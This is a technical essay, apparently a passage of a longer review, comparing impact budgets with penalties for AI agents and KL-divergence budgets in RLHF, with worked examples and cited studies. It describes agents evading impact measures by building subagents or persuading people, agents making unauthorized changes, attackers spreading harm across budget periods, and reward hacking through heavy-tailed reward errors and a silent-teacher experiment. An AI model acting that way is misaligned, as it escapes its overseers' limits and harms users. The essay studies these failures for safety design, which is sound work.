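$$\text{constrained: } \max_a u(a) \;\text{ subject to }\; I(a) \le R \qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } \max_a \; u(a) - \frac{I(a)}{R}$$

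Raising R makes both the constrained agent and the scaled agent bolder, but in different ways. The constrained agent takes the best plan it can find within a search radius of R. The scaled agent uses R as the exchange rate between impact and utility, so its penalty weight is 1/R.

Turner illustrated the difference with odd jobs, in which hours stand for impact. Mowing a lawn pays \$20 for one hour, tending a garden pays \$15 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays \$45 for four hours. A worker with a budget of one to three hours mows the lawn, and a worker with four hours delivers newspapers.

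Another worker puts a price on time instead. At \$11.25 an hour, the newspaper route's average pay (45/4), mowing leaves a surplus of \$8.75, the garden \$3.75 and the newspapers nothing. The worker should switch from mowing to the newspaper route only when an hour is worth less than \$8.33, because the route takes three hours more and earns only \$25 more. The scaled agent likewise compares the value the next plan adds with the impact it adds.

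Any plan that a scaled agent chooses at some exchange rate is also optimal under a budget equal to that plan's impact. If another plan within that budget had higher utility, it would also have had a higher penalized score, and the scaled agent would have chosen it.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose the worker could also wash cars, for \$30 and three hours. Washing cars is the best job if the worker has exactly three hours to spend. But no price on time makes it the best, because mowing beats it whenever an hour is worth more than \$5, and the newspaper route beats it whenever an hour is worth less than \$15. The non-convex examples showed this gap for continuous choices, and it also occurs with an ordinary list of options.

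A budget therefore gives the designer more plans to choose from. Turner still preferred the scaled form, because it reflects diminishing returns and because R tends to have to be larger before the agent chooses a catastrophic plan. Suppose doing nothing has no utility and no impact, a reasonable plan has utility 0.7 and impact 1, and a catastrophic plan has utility 1 by the flawed task objective and impact 10. The constrained agent switches to the reasonable plan at R = 1 and to the catastrophic plan at R = 10. The scaled agent makes the same switches at about R = 1.4 and at R = (10 − 1)/(1 − 0.7) = 30. The designer can therefore overshoot the smallest R that yields the reasonable plan by a factor of 21 before the scaled agent chooses the catastrophic one, compared with a factor of 10 under a budget.

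That advantage depends on utility having an upper bound. If the flawed objective scored the catastrophe at 100, the scaled agent would choose it as soon as R passed 0.1 and would never choose the reasonable plan. The constrained agent would still choose the catastrophe only at R = 10, because a plan's score doesn't affect whether it fits the budget.

### How much room for error

Turner also worked out when a designer can raise R without stumbling onto a catastrophe. A setting has an α-buffer if catastrophes cannot appear until R is at least 1 + α times the value by which the agent has moved on to reasonable plans. The simplest criterion needs only the ratio between two impacts and a gap in utility:

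$$\frac{\text{smallest catastrophic impact}}{\text{largest reasonable impact}} \;\ge\; \frac{1+\alpha}{\text{utility gap between the best and worst reasonable plans}}$$

Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, the largest impact of any reasonable plan is 1, every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10, and the utility gap is 0.3. The best reasonable plan has at least 0.3 more utility than any plan too poor to count as reasonable, and at most 1 more impact, so it beats all such plans once R exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A catastrophe gains at most 1 in utility over doing nothing and adds at least 10 in impact, so it cannot win while R is below 10. The ratio of 10 to 1/0.3 is 3, so α = 2.

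If the designer also knows that the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, the margin grows. A catastrophic plan then gains at most 0.6 in utility over that plan and adds at least 9 in impact, so the agent cannot prefer the catastrophic plan until R reaches 15, about 4.5 times 3.3.

Armstrong and Levinstein feared that tuning could take an agent straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. With a 2-buffer, a designer who starts with a low R and doubles it each time cannot cause that jump, because doubling is less than the guaranteed factor of 3.

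Under the same assumptions, a budget gives a stronger guarantee. Every reasonable plan is available at R = 1, and no catastrophic plan is available below R = 10, so these thresholds differ by a factor of 10 whatever the utility gap. Turner prefers the scaled form because of where catastrophes tend to appear. A designer who wants a guarantee, and who knows more about impacts than about utilities, does better with a budget.

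A budget can also work with a less accurate impact measure than a penalty can. Naiff and Goel point out that if a designer only wants to keep the agent within some tolerance, the measure needs to be precise only below that tolerance. Above it, the measure only has to show correctly that the impact is too high. When people disagree about how impactful an action is, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest estimate. Under a budget, this can make the agent less useful, but it doesn't allow a dangerous plan.

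### Harm below the limit

The main objection to a budget is that harm below the limit is free. Take two plans that would both complete a repair:

| Plan | Utility | Impact | Score with a penalty weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.01 | 6 | 0.41 |

With a budget of 6, the agent picks plan B, causing five extra units of impact to gain 0.01 units of utility. With a penalty weight of 0.1, or any weight above 0.002, it picks plan A. Cutting the budget to 5 would fix this case, but it would also block the next repair that needs an impact of 6.

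Language model agents sometimes cause impact that gains them almost nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change the agent made with a list of changes the user had authorized. Agents made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. One such change was commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked the agent to answer a customer.

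Some of the unauthorized changes came from agents guessing at ambiguous requests when the instructions said to ask. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included unauthorized changes. Still, DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%, though they completed nearly the same share of tasks, 87.6% and 88.1%. The additional changes evidently did little to improve task success, and a budget loose enough to allow ordinary work might have allowed many of them too.

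Victoria Krakovna, who developed a related impact measure based on which states the agent can still reach, objects to budgets because some irreversible acts are worthwhile. A robot on its way to a fire should kick a bucket out of its path even if the contents are lost for good, and a low penalty weight would allow this while a ban on irreversible acts would not. Turner similarly wrote that constraints seem too rigid for general use, in a list of criteria for impact measures that he has since disowned.

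Krakovna's example is weaker than it looks, because a designer who knows about the fire and can lower the weight could raise the budget instead. The objection is stronger when one agent handles both trivial and urgent jobs and nobody adjusts the weight or the budget between jobs. A penalty then lets the agent have a larger impact during the urgent job, provided the task reward reflects the urgency.

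A designer can meet both objections with a budget and one small charge on total impact:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - w\,I(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\pi) \le d$$

Here I(π) is the total impact of policy π, d is the budget and w is the charge per unit. With d = 6 and w = 0.01, plan A scores 0.99 and plan B 0.95, so the agent picks A. The budget can stay at 6 or go higher for repairs that need it.

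The charge cannot make the agent very timid. Suppose the best policy within the budget has task value J\* and impact I\*, and the agent picks a policy with impact I. The agent's policy scores at least as high after the charge, so its task value is at least J\* − w(I\* − I). Since I\* is at most d and I is at least zero, the loss in task value is at most *wd*, which here is 0.06. A designer can therefore set *w* by dividing the most task value the agent may give up to be tidy by the budget.

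In the earlier repair problem, with a task value of 20x − x² and a budget of 7, a charge of 0.5 per unit of effort changes nothing, because the agent still stops at 7. On the less valuable repair, 12x − x², the same charge cuts effort from 6 to 5.75 and task value from 36 to 35.94. The agent drops only the last changes, which added little value. If each mechanism had its own charge, the charges would add up as penalties do, although the total task value lost to them could not exceed the sum of the separate limits *wd*. A single charge on total impact avoids this accumulation and is easier to reason about.

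The charge also helps with cleaning up. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it so the wind doesn't knock over a vase. If the measure compares the outcome with a world where the agent never acted, a small charge gives the agent a reason to close the door, whereas an agent with unused budget has none. But the same charge also slightly rewards an agent for putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Making the charge smaller than the value of a finished task doesn't solve this, because the agent has already collected its reward by then. The designer has to reward the lasting result, such as the vase being intact at the end.

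A language model without an explicit charge may apply its own exchange rates. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether a model will pay to avoid harming an animal when it sees both the animal and the price. Every model in the test drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. If a system's owner cares equally about two kinds of harm, the charge has to explicitly weight them equally.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives low impact much more weight than a small penalty would. Nayebi's agent has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the task score can never outweigh the impact score. This protects people well when the agent waits for approval before acting, as it does in Nayebi's model. It would be much less useful for an agent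 that has to make hundreds of small repairs unattended, since every repair has some impact.

### Choosing a unit

A budget needs a unit that people can measure where the agent works. Attainable utility is hard to use as that unit outside small problems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing impact measures need to observe the environment's state, which limits them to simple settings such as grid worlds. An agent on the open internet can observe only a small part of what it affects.

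Nayebi's version relaxes this requirement, because the agent needs only beliefs about the state. It uses those beliefs to compare what the agent expects on each auxiliary goal before and after the action. For language models, Nayebi suggests estimating the distance from the model's internal representations in a single pass, but acknowledges that agents working with tools for hours will need richer training data. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) evaluates agents by using records of their behaviour to estimate their empowerment, meaning how much control they have over what happens next. Turner and colleagues noted that empowerment's value depends on how one encodes the agent's actions, which is a drawback for a unit in a budget.

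Impact can be measured in simpler units for agents that act through software tools. One is the number of changes the user did not authorize, as in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. A program can count these from the agent's logs, but the count gives a stray comment the same weight as a deleted customer record.

Reversibility is a better guide to severity. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts the actions of language model agents into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact undo, those the agent can compensate for but not fully undo, and those that nothing can repair. For the maintenance agent, these might be reading a log, editing a file under version control, sending a customer a wrong invoice and deleting the only copy of a table. The paper points out that after an action of the third or fourth class, a better model or prompt can't remove the harm. Better tools can make some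 of these actions reversible in the first place. If the database keeps deleted tables for thirty days, a deletion moves into the second class, and the agent can do more work within the same budget.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) charges each action for its residual loss, meaning what remains lost after refunds, recovery and compensation. Because this loss is uncertain, the charge is set at a level that the true loss exceeds only 5% of the time. In a simulation of purchasing agents placing a mix of refundable and final orders, agents charged this way completed 1.8 times as much business by value as agents under a cap on face value.

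Setting charges too low is riskier than setting them too high. In the same simulation, when charges were half their proper value, 32% of runs exceeded the company's real tolerance for loss, and the accounts showed no sign of trouble. At four times their proper value, only 5% of the proposed business went through, which is costly but easy to notice. A designer who is unsure what to charge should therefore start high.

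A budget doesn't help if its unit measures the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste. The plant may switch to a process that produces less waste overall but more of a toxic kind. It could do the same under a budget on the mass of waste.

### The first setting and the increases

Turner's buffer is relative, so it doesn't determine the first budget. R = 1 isn't necessarily safe, because 1 could stand for any amount of impact. Turner suggests finding a plainly harmless action, such as making one paperclip, setting the budget to its impact, and increasing the budget by that amount. For the maintenance agent, the first budget might cover one edit to a file under version control.

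The designer then raises the budget until the agent does useful work, in small increments or by a factor well inside the buffer. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent may foresee long-term effects that the people checking it do not, so a setting can look safe when it isn't. The designer should therefore keep each new budget in place long enough for slow effects to appear, and make the first increases in a simulation if one is available.

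It also helps to decide in advance what happens when the budget runs out. Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which is about governing military agents, proposes scoring every tool call from 0 to 1 for irreversibility and keeping a running total. When the total reaches the budget the commander set for the mission, the agent needs fresh human authorization. The agent also has to show its planned sequence of tool calls and how much of the budget they would use, so a person can step in before it reaches the limit.

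This partly answers the complaint about rigidity, since the robot on its way to the fire can ask for an exception if there is time. In Mohammadi's scheme, the approving authority issues a separate, recorded allowance so that an approved exception doesn't become the new limit. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 such exceptions per period restored 93% of the ordinary business that an exhausted budget would have blocked, and added \$75,000 of recorded exposure.

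### A step, an episode or a deployment

A budget also needs a period. With a limit on each step, the maintenance agent could not delete a large table at once but could empty it row by row. A stepwise inaction baseline makes this worse, because each comparison starts from the state left by the last action, so no single comparison shows the gradual loss of the table.

An episode, such as one repair, is often the natural period for a budget, since people judge repairs as wholes. The designer can add up the impact of each step, or compare the final state with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Opening a door and closing it again counts as two changes by the first method and none by the second. Adding up the steps is safer when an intermediate state could do damage, such as a database left half moved. Comparing final states is fairer to an agent that cleans up after itself.

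The impact of individually harmless episodes adds up over a deployment, so a budget of 7 units per repair allows 2,100 units over 300 repairs. Someone who tricks the agent can also exploit the budget's refills. When Mohammadi's simulated attacker spread a campaign over three periods, 72% of it got through. A single flat limit over the longer horizon either stopped ordinary work or made no difference. Mohammadi describes short periods as limiting bursts and long ones as limiting campaigns. Since overlapping budgets do not compound, a designer can use both, perhaps 7 units per repair and 300 per month.

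A budget's scope matters as well as its period. Mohammadi's simulation had fifty purchasing agents, each with a cap of \$50,000 per order, at a company that tolerated \$250,000 of exposure in a trading day. When a price alert prompted them all to buy at once, every order was within its cap, but the total exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With a thousand agents, it averaged 48 times the tolerance. A shared budget kept the total within the tolerance at every size, as long as the charges were right.

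### Agents that create agents

Many language model agents can start other agents to handle part of a job. An impact measure based only on the first agent's abilities can miss everything the others do. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how this defeats attainable utility preservation in a grid world. The agent builds a second robot and programs it to stand still for two turns, then do whatever serves the first agent's goal. Building the robot doesn't change how well the first agent could pursue its auxiliary goal, because the robot won't interfere in those two turns, so the measured impact is zero. From then on the first agent does nothing, which also incurs no penalty under stepwise inaction, while the second robot acts without restriction.

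Neither a budget nor a larger penalty weight helps here, because a measured impact of zero fits within any budget and incurs no penalty at any weight. The measure has to change. Naiff and Goel note that the problem affects measures defined by the agent's own abilities. Measures defined by the state of the world, such as how many records have changed, register the harm whoever causes it. They add that an agent could get around a measure of its own abilities without building anything, by persuading a person to act for it.

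In software, the most direct remedy is to charge everything to one account. Mohammadi's accounts form a hierarchy, and each action counts against the agent, the workflow it belongs to and the organization that owns them. If the maintenance agent starts five helpers, their changes count against the budget for the same repair. A trusted program outside the agents decides how much each action is charged, so a helper cannot lower the charge by describing a final payment as refundable.

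Nayebi also proposes that every new agent inherit its creator's safety objectives verbatim. This works only while nobody tampers with the copies. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. A shared account that the agents cannot edit is still useful if a copy has been tampered with, because it charges for an agent's effects on the system, whatever its objectives.

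## Budgeting divergence from a reference policy

A designer has to observe or predict an agent's effects on the world to measure its impact. Divergence from a reference policy is easier to measure, because a program can calculate it from the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. A language model produces these probabilities for every token (a word or piece of a word). It is harder to know what an agent can do within a divergence budget of a given number of nats.

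In a single situation, the KL divergence of a policy π from a reference π₀ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and infinite if the agent sometimes does something the reference never does. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) interpret it as how much evidence an observer would get, on average, from watching the agent act, that the agent rather than the reference was choosing the actions.

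### The policy that both forms share

Suppose each action earns a reward r(a) and the designer subtracts β for every nat of divergence. To find the best policy, set the derivative of the penalized objective with respect to each π(a) to zero, with a multiplier ν that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$r(a) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta - \nu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

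Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this policy as the reference tilted towards high-reward responses. A large β keeps the agent near the reference, and as β approaches zero the agent chooses only the highest-reward actions among those the reference might take. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reaches the same policy by rewriting the penalized objective as a constant minus a multiple of the divergence from that policy.

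With a budget, the designer maximizes reward subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ d. If the budget binds, the Lagrangian has the same form as the penalized objective, with β as the multiplier, so the solution has the same formula. But the designer now fixes the divergence, and the algorithm solves for β.

Take a reference that chooses a bold action 10% of the time, where the bold action earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A budget of 0.1 nats lets the agent choose it about 26% of the time. The odds rise from 1/9 to about 0.35, a factor of 3.1, so 1/β = ln 3.1 and β is about 0.88. A designer who had set a penalty weight of 0.88 would have got the same agent. The two designs come apart when the reward changes scale:

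| Reward for the bold action | Penalty, β = 0.88 | Divergence | Budget of 0.1 nats | β that meets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.02 nats | 26% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.10 nats | 26% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.55 nats | 26% | 1.76 |

If the reward doubles because the task matters twice as much, the penalized agent's response may be reasonable. But the reward often doubles for other reasons, such as a retrained reward model producing larger scores.

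*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) notes that the same β produces different divergences in models of different sizes. Its experiments used a controller that adjusted β to hold the divergence at 0.15, so that every model could move about equally far from its reference policy. This made comparisons between models cleaner, but the main findings also held with a fixed β.

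Cohen and colleagues had more trouble with a fixed penalty per token. Once their agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful. They switched to a network that took a divergence budget as an input and was built so that it could not exceed it. A third option is to scale the penalty with the reward. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains a model to locate items on a screen, multiplies β by the current reward divided by the maximum reward, and reports a gain of 1.8% over the best fixed β tested.

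### Several divergence terms

When two penalties use the same reference policy, their weights add. If two teams each add a KL penalty with β = 0.88, the total is 1.76 and the agent takes the bold action only 16% of the time. Its divergence falls from 0.1 nats to about 0.02, less than a fifth of what either team intended. With two budgets, the smaller one binds, so under two budgets of 0.1 nats the agent still takes the bold action 26% of the time.

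With two different references, the penalties also move the point towards which they pull. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution, and *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) observes that the problem is equivalent to one with a single reference, a weighted geometric mean of the originals. For penalty weights β₁ and β₂ with sum β, the best policy is

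$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_1(a)^{\beta_1/\beta}\;\pi_2(a)^{\beta_2/\beta}\; e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

With a geometric mean, any one reference can make an action very rare by giving it a very low probability. If one reference takes an action half the time and the other takes it one time in a million, the equally weighted geometric mean takes it about one time in a thousand, whereas an ordinary average would take it a quarter of the time. *COSMO* (2026), a method for combining the predictions of several expert models, shows that this effect comes from measuring divergence from the agent to each reference. Measuring it from each reference to the agent produces the ordinary average.

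Divergence budgets for two reference policies can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose an earlier version of the maintenance agent takes the bold action 10% of the time, and a record of the company's engineers shows them taking it 60% of the time. A budget of 0.1 nats from the first caps the agent at 26%, but a budget of 0.1 nats from the second requires at least 38%, so no policy satisfies both. Two penalties with β = 0.88 would still produce a policy, which would take the bold action 42% of the time and be 0.35 nats from the earlier agent. The designer could not tell from that result that the two references conflict.

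A designer can check for such a conflict before training. The algebra in *COSMO* splits a weighted average of divergences into two parts:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,g) - \ln G, \qquad G = \sum_a \prod_i \pi_i(a)^{w_i}$$

The weights sum to 1 and g is the geometric mean. The first part is never negative, so every policy's average divergence is at least −ln G. For the two references above, with equal weights, −ln G is about 0.17 nats, which rules out two budgets of 0.1. Both budgets have to rise to roughly 0.17 before any policy fits, and the first policy to fit takes the bold action 31% of the time.

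There is little evidence on how stacked references behave in real training. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* notes that the exact solution had been tested with only two references.

### An allowance for each objective

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use KL budgets to decide how much say each objective has. At every training step, their algorithm computes a separate improved policy for each objective k:

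$$q_k(a\,|\,s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a\,|\,s)\; e^{Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k}$$

Here Q<sub>k</sub> is the expected future reward for that objective, and the algorithm solves for η<sub>k</sub> so that q<sub>k</sub> stays within ε<sub>k</sub> nats of the current policy. It then fits one new policy to all the q<sub>k</sub>.

Because η<sub>k</sub> grows in proportion to the reward, the scale of each objective's rewards does not affect the policy. In a toy problem with three actions and two objectives, Abdolmaleki and colleagues multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20. The agent trained on a weighted sum switched to the action that was best for the first objective, even with weights meant to favour the second, while the agent with allowances kept the same policies. In a simulated humanoid that had to run while saving energy, making the energy penalty ten times larger stopped the weighted-sum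 agents from running well, but not the agents with allowances. On a motion-capture task whose objectives mostly agreed, the weighted sum scored slightly better on the standard measure of how many trade-offs a method covers, although the policies with allowances looked more natural.

A larger ε<sub>k</sub> gives an objective more influence, so these allowances do not cap harm. Raising the allowance of a cautious objective makes the agent more timid, and setting it to zero switches that objective off. The allowances also do not prevent cautious objectives from compounding, because the fitting step, taken on its own, averages the improved policies. Suppose the current policy takes the bold action half the time, the task objective would move it to 72%, and a cautious objective would move it to 28%. With one of each, the average stays at 50%, but with three copies of the cautious objective it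 falls to 39%, and each later step lowers it further. Equal allowances solve the problem of units, but a designer still has to find and merge the duplicates.

### Many steps

An agent that takes many actions accumulates divergence. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total for a run of T steps is the expected sum of the divergences at each step:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{run}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,h_t)\big)\Big]$$

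Here h<sub>t</sub> is everything that has happened before step t. The environment's responses add nothing to the divergence because they have the same probabilities under both policies.

A limit of 0.1 nats per step allows 5 nats over a repair of 50 steps and 50 nats over one of 500. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states the budget this way, as a constant times the length of the text. A budget that grows with length suits a property such as style, which should differ by about the same amount throughout, but it suits safety less well, since one bad action can do as much damage in a long run as in a short one. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total divergence.

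Some training methods instead limit how far the policy diverges in each update. *TROLL* (2025) does this for language models. When an update exceeds the limit, it replaces the new policy with a weighted geometric mean of the new and old ones, solving for the weight that just meets the limit. This keeps training stable, but many small updates can still move the model far from its starting policy. Keeping the agent near a trusted policy requires a budget for divergence from that policy.

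### What a few nats allow

The total matters because an agent can spend it all on one rare event. The cheapest way to make an event more likely is to scale up every run that contains it by the same factor and scale down the rest. The divergence is then the same as between two biased coins. For an event that the reference causes one time in a million, the budget for a whole run sets this ceiling:

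| Budget for the run | Highest possible chance of the event |
|---|---|
| 0.00036 nats | 0.01% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 41% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% |

These are worst cases, which an agent would approach only if the event raised its reward enough. A flawed reward can create that incentive, for instance if deleting a table makes a failing test pass. A divergence budget alone would have to be as small as 0.00036 nats to guarantee that the agent's chance of unrecoverable data loss stays below one in ten thousand, and the agent could then hardly differ from the reference at all. A separate budget on the probability of data loss gives the same guarantee and leaves the agent free to differ in harmless ways.

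The ceiling also assumes that the reference causes the event so rarely. The reference is usually a model trained to imitate trusted people, and a small divergence from the model does not imply a small divergence from the people. Suppose the trusted engineers never delete a certain table, but the model deletes it one time in a thousand because its training data cannot rule out deletion. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the engineers.

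Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be large in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, giving simpler hypotheses more weight. One hypothesis is that the people behave normally until some event happens for the first time and maximize reward from then on. No past data count against it, because the event has never happened. Its weight relative to the ordinary hypothesis depends only on how much longer its description is, and each extra bit adds about 0.7 nats to the divergence the agent needs to act on it. Once the event occurs, the agent can use that much of its divergence budget once and then pursue reward freely, even if the people it was supposed to resemble never would. More training data barely help, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

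They tested a weaker version of the idea on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a teacher in 256-token conversations, and its reward was how positive an automatic classifier rated a student's replies. The untrained model served as the reference and also wrote the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the agent used much of the budget early to establish a pattern in which both sides said nothing, and continuing the pattern used almost no more. With 10 nats, it did this less completely.

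GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. With ten nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers meet a student's remarks with repeated silence even that often. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silent turns were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token was lower.

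The experiment covers one unusual task and seven training runs, three with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. The researchers discarded one run because it had learned too little. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested, since silence is a simple habit that happens to score well, whereas the theorem concerns policies that are simple *because* they maximize reward. It does show that a budget can let an agent abandon ordinary conversation even when it looks tight per token, at under 0.08 nats averaged over the whole transcript.

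Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference policy as the remedy. It keeps every plausible hypothesis about the trusted people, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose the engineers edit a file 90% of the time and delete it 10% of the time under one plausible hypothesis, and 98% and 2% under another. The pessimistic reference edits with probability 0.90, deletes with probability 0.02, and asks for help with probability 0.08. As long as the true policy is among the plausible hypotheses, any policy within a given budget of this reference is also within that budget of the true policy. If even one plausible hypothesis assigns zero probability to deleting the file, no finite budget allows the agent to delete it.

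This reference builds pessimism about risk into the divergence measure, so keeping a separate pessimistic penalty would count the same uncertainty twice. It can also use up the budget by itself. In the example, an agent that had to act every time would use at least −ln 0.92, or 0.083 nats, on each such decision, so it needs permission to ask for help instead. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody has a practical way to compute such a reference for a large model, so their evidence for it is purely theoretical.

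### When the reward has extreme errors

A divergence budget can also fail when the reference is exactly right. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a reward equal to true value plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. They prove that some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the reference, while being no more useful than the reference.

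Suppose the chance that a response from the reference has an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur one time in a billion. An agent that produces such responses 1% of the time gains at least about 10 in expected reward, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it seeks errors above a million, it needs them only once in 100,000 responses for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With a lighter tail, where the chance falls as e<sup>−t</sup>, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats however large t is.

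Therefore, neither lowering the budget nor raising the penalty weight helps with heavy tails. Bounding the reward does prevent the problem, but it would not have helped in the silent-teacher experiment, where the reward was already bounded between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping rewards can distort some tasks. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

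Current reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger of the two, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores on Llama's text looked roughly like a bell curve. They then searched for text that would exploit Starling. A policy that used their best example 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of divergence, which is very little reward for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Even with light tails, their guarantee that more optimization brings more true value requires the error to be independent of that value, an assumption they think is false in practice.

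### Budgets on harmful responses

Developers usually apply KL terms in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's judgements and then trains a language model to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that much research in the field concerns how to use a "KL budget". Other work keeps the KL term and adds a budget for harm.

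In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers to rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness ratings and a cost model on the harmlessness ratings, then maximized reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. After three rounds, people flagged 2.45% of the model's responses as harmful, down from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B. Later rounds also used new data, including deliberate attacks on the model, so the drop cannot be credited to the cost limit alone.

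They compared the adjustable multiplier with fixed penalties at seven weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. The extreme weights improved either harmlessness or helpfulness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier. A fixed weight between the ones they tested might have come closer.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to stay under the limit, but a rule for every response was hard to train, so they limited the average instead, which can hide a few very harmful responses. Later work has tried to strengthen the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not establish how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and builds a version that aims to meet it with high confidence. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe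 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for conversations that continue indefinitely, where earlier methods had only experimental support. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training to satisfy the constraints, including the altered copies used only to gather feedback.

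*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, but applies it only above the limit. According to the paper, the usual guarantees for multipliers hold on average over training, and averaging the parameters of a large model isn't useful. This penalty avoids most compounding. In the earlier repair problem, three penalties of 6 per unit that start only above x = 7 leave the agent at 7, just as one does. However, the paper's bound requires the weight to be at least the maximum reward divided by the violation the designer will tolerate, so a maximum reward of 100 and a tolerance of 0.1 require a weight of at least 1,000. Its experiments use a moderate weight instead.

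Most of these methods budget harm but keep β fixed. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general case, with fixed weights for soft preferences, multipliers for firm requirements and one KL penalty. This mixture can work well because a single fixed penalty does not compound with the budgets. In the earlier example of the bold action, with β = 0.88, suppose a rule also limits the agent to taking that action at most 20% of the time. The KL penalty alone would allow 26%, so the rule binds, and a multiplier of about 0.29 brings the agent to exactly 20%. If the reward doubles, the multiplier rises to about 1.29 and the agent stays at 20%. With the original reward and a limit of 30%, the multiplier would be zero and the agent would stay at 26%.

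*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) tested a design of this type on stored pairs of responses from the dataset behind Safe RLHF. It maximized safety and set a floor for helpfulness. The original policy missed the floor by 0.24, and the trained policy missed it by less than 0.001 while becoming safer, according to the learned reward models. The trained policy met the floor on 7,000 new examples. Choosing between two stored responses is much easier than writing a new one, so this tests the optimization more than it tests a working assistant.

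A designer can also add a harm budget without retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) estimates a single multiplier on a small calibration set and uses it to score candidate responses from a frozen model. Its best variant, which generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to methods that retrain the model. Changing the limit requires recalibrating only the multiplier.

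### Choosing the thresholds together

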